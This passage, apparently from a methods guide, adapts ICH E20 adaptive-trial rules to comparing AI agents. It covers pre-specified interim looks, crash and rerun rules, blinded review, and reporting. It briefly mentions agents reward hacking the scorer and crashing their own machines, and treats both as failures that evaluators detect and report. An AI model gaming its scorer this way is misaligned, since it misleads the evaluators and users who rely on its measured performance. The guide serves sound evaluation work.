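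The most detailed rules for adaptive trials are in E20, the draft guideline published by the FDA and written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation between countries. It asks sponsors to specify the following before a trial begins:

- the number and timing of the interim looks
- what may change at each look, and the rule for changing it
- the main analysis, and the estimand it is meant to estimate
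- how the trial will keep interim results confidential

Sponsors also have to justify using an adaptive design. If they need simulations to understand the design, the simulations should compare it with a simpler one under a range of plausible assumptions. They should report the false positive rate, the power, the bias of the estimates and the coverage of the intervals. With 10,000 simulated evaluations, an estimate of a 5% false positive rate is accurate to about 0.4 percentage points.

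Under E20, a statistical group outside the sponsor prepares the interim analyses for the independent monitoring committee, which recommends whether to continue. The sponsor should generally learn only the recommendation, although it may see key results if the committee recommends stopping. But a recommended sample size that depends on the observed effect can reveal that effect to anyone who knows the rule for setting it, so E20 suggests allowing only a few possible sizes.

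E20 was still a draft when its status was last confirmed. ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September, marked "Not for implementation". Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies generally praised the draft but objected that it seemed to require more justification for adaptive designs than for ordinary ones. Patra and Jha, whose review covers work up to October 2026, still describe E20 as a draft. The ICH Assembly met again on 17 and 18 November. GMP Publishing's *ICH*, a trade news page, reports that the Assembly adopted a drug stability guideline, among other things, but mentions no final version of E20.

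### A plan for agent evaluations

An evaluator can fit the equivalent of a trial protocol on one or two pages. It should fix these points before the first scored episode:

- the estimand, the tasks, and the exact versions of the agents, scaffolds and scorer
- the looks, thresholds, maximum number of episodes and method of estimation, with simulated error rates
- the minimum number of episodes needed for the safety questions, since 31 clean episodes rule out only harm rates above about 9%
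- the rules for crashes, reward hacking and rescoring
- who can see which agent is ahead

The rule for crashes should depend on their cause. If a server fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, staff can rerun the episode, regardless of which agent was running or how well it was doing. If the agent fills the disk or shuts down its own machine, the episode counts as a failure. Suppose an agent does this in 10% of episodes and succeeds in half of the others. Its success rate is 45%, but rerunning the crashed episodes until they finish without a crash would raise the measured rate to 50%. Someone who doesn't know which agent is ahead should classify the unclear cases.

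Reviewers should check both agents' episodes for reward hacking by the same procedure, and finish before each look. In the earlier O'Brien–Fleming example, the evaluation stopped at the second look with B ahead by 45 successes to 31. If five of B's successes turn out to be hacks, z falls from 2.58 to 1.63, below the threshold of 2.454. The evaluator can then resume and use the third look as planned, provided the review would have been the same whatever the result. A hacked success normally counts as a failure, and the report should give the number of hacks separately.

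If staff find a mistake in the scorer, they should correct it and rescore every episode of both agents. Rescoring only the surprising results would favour whichever agent the staff expected to win.

After the evaluation, the report should include:

- the original plan and every departure from it, with dates
- the planned and actual number of episodes, and the results at each look
- the reason for stopping, who decided, and who paid for the evaluation
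- the ordinary and adjusted estimates, with intervals
- all crashes, reruns, exclusions and hacks, by agent
- the results before and after any rescoring
- the number of configurations tried before the one reported

The item about who decided to stop follows *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the reporting guidance for randomized trials, which also covers the funder's role in the decision. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, an earlier systematic review, found that reports of stopped trials often did not explain the decision adequately.

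### When the decision is due within days

A developer choosing between two agents this week cannot convene an outside committee for every comparison, but most of the other safeguards take little effort. The developer can reuse the plan and simulation code, so preparing them might take a few hours for the first evaluation and less for later ones. A script can hide the interim results, and a colleague from another team can rule on disputed episodes. These safeguards are enough for a choice between two prompts. Outside reviewers should check a public claim that an agent is safe, because the developer has a strong interest in the answer and other people bear the risk if the claim is wrong.

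The developer can also act on an early result and still finish the evaluation. If B wins at Pocock's first look, after 36 episodes per agent, the developer can choose B that day and still run the remaining 72 episodes per agent. If the developer does this after every early win or loss, the final sample size no longer depends on the results, and the ordinary estimate from all 108 episodes per agent has no stopping bias. Its standard error is 6.5 points. The extra episodes cost $14,400, so the developer gets a faster decision but saves no money. This is worthwhile if the developer will publish the size of the improvement or use it to set prices, but not if the only question was which agent to use. Investigators in a clinical trial often cannot do the same, because they would have to give more patients a treatment that already appears worse.

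### What evaluators can rerun

An evaluator can start both agents from the same state by restoring a saved virtual machine, whereas a clinical trial cannot return a patient to the first day of an illness. This makes paired comparisons possible and lets outsiders check a disputed result by rerunning both agents on the same tasks. If the evaluator publishes the full records, as the AV-AIVAT study did with its poker hands, others can also apply a different scorer or check that the evaluator followed the stopping rule, without paying for new episodes.

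A rerun, however, is a new random episode, not a replay. The agent may choose different tokens, and a hosted model may have changed since the first run. Staff should therefore keep the original outcome and report the rerun separately. If they reran each failure once and counted any success, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would appear to succeed 75% of the time. For tasks on live websites or with real customers, an evaluator has to rely on records made during the first run, as a clinical investigator does.
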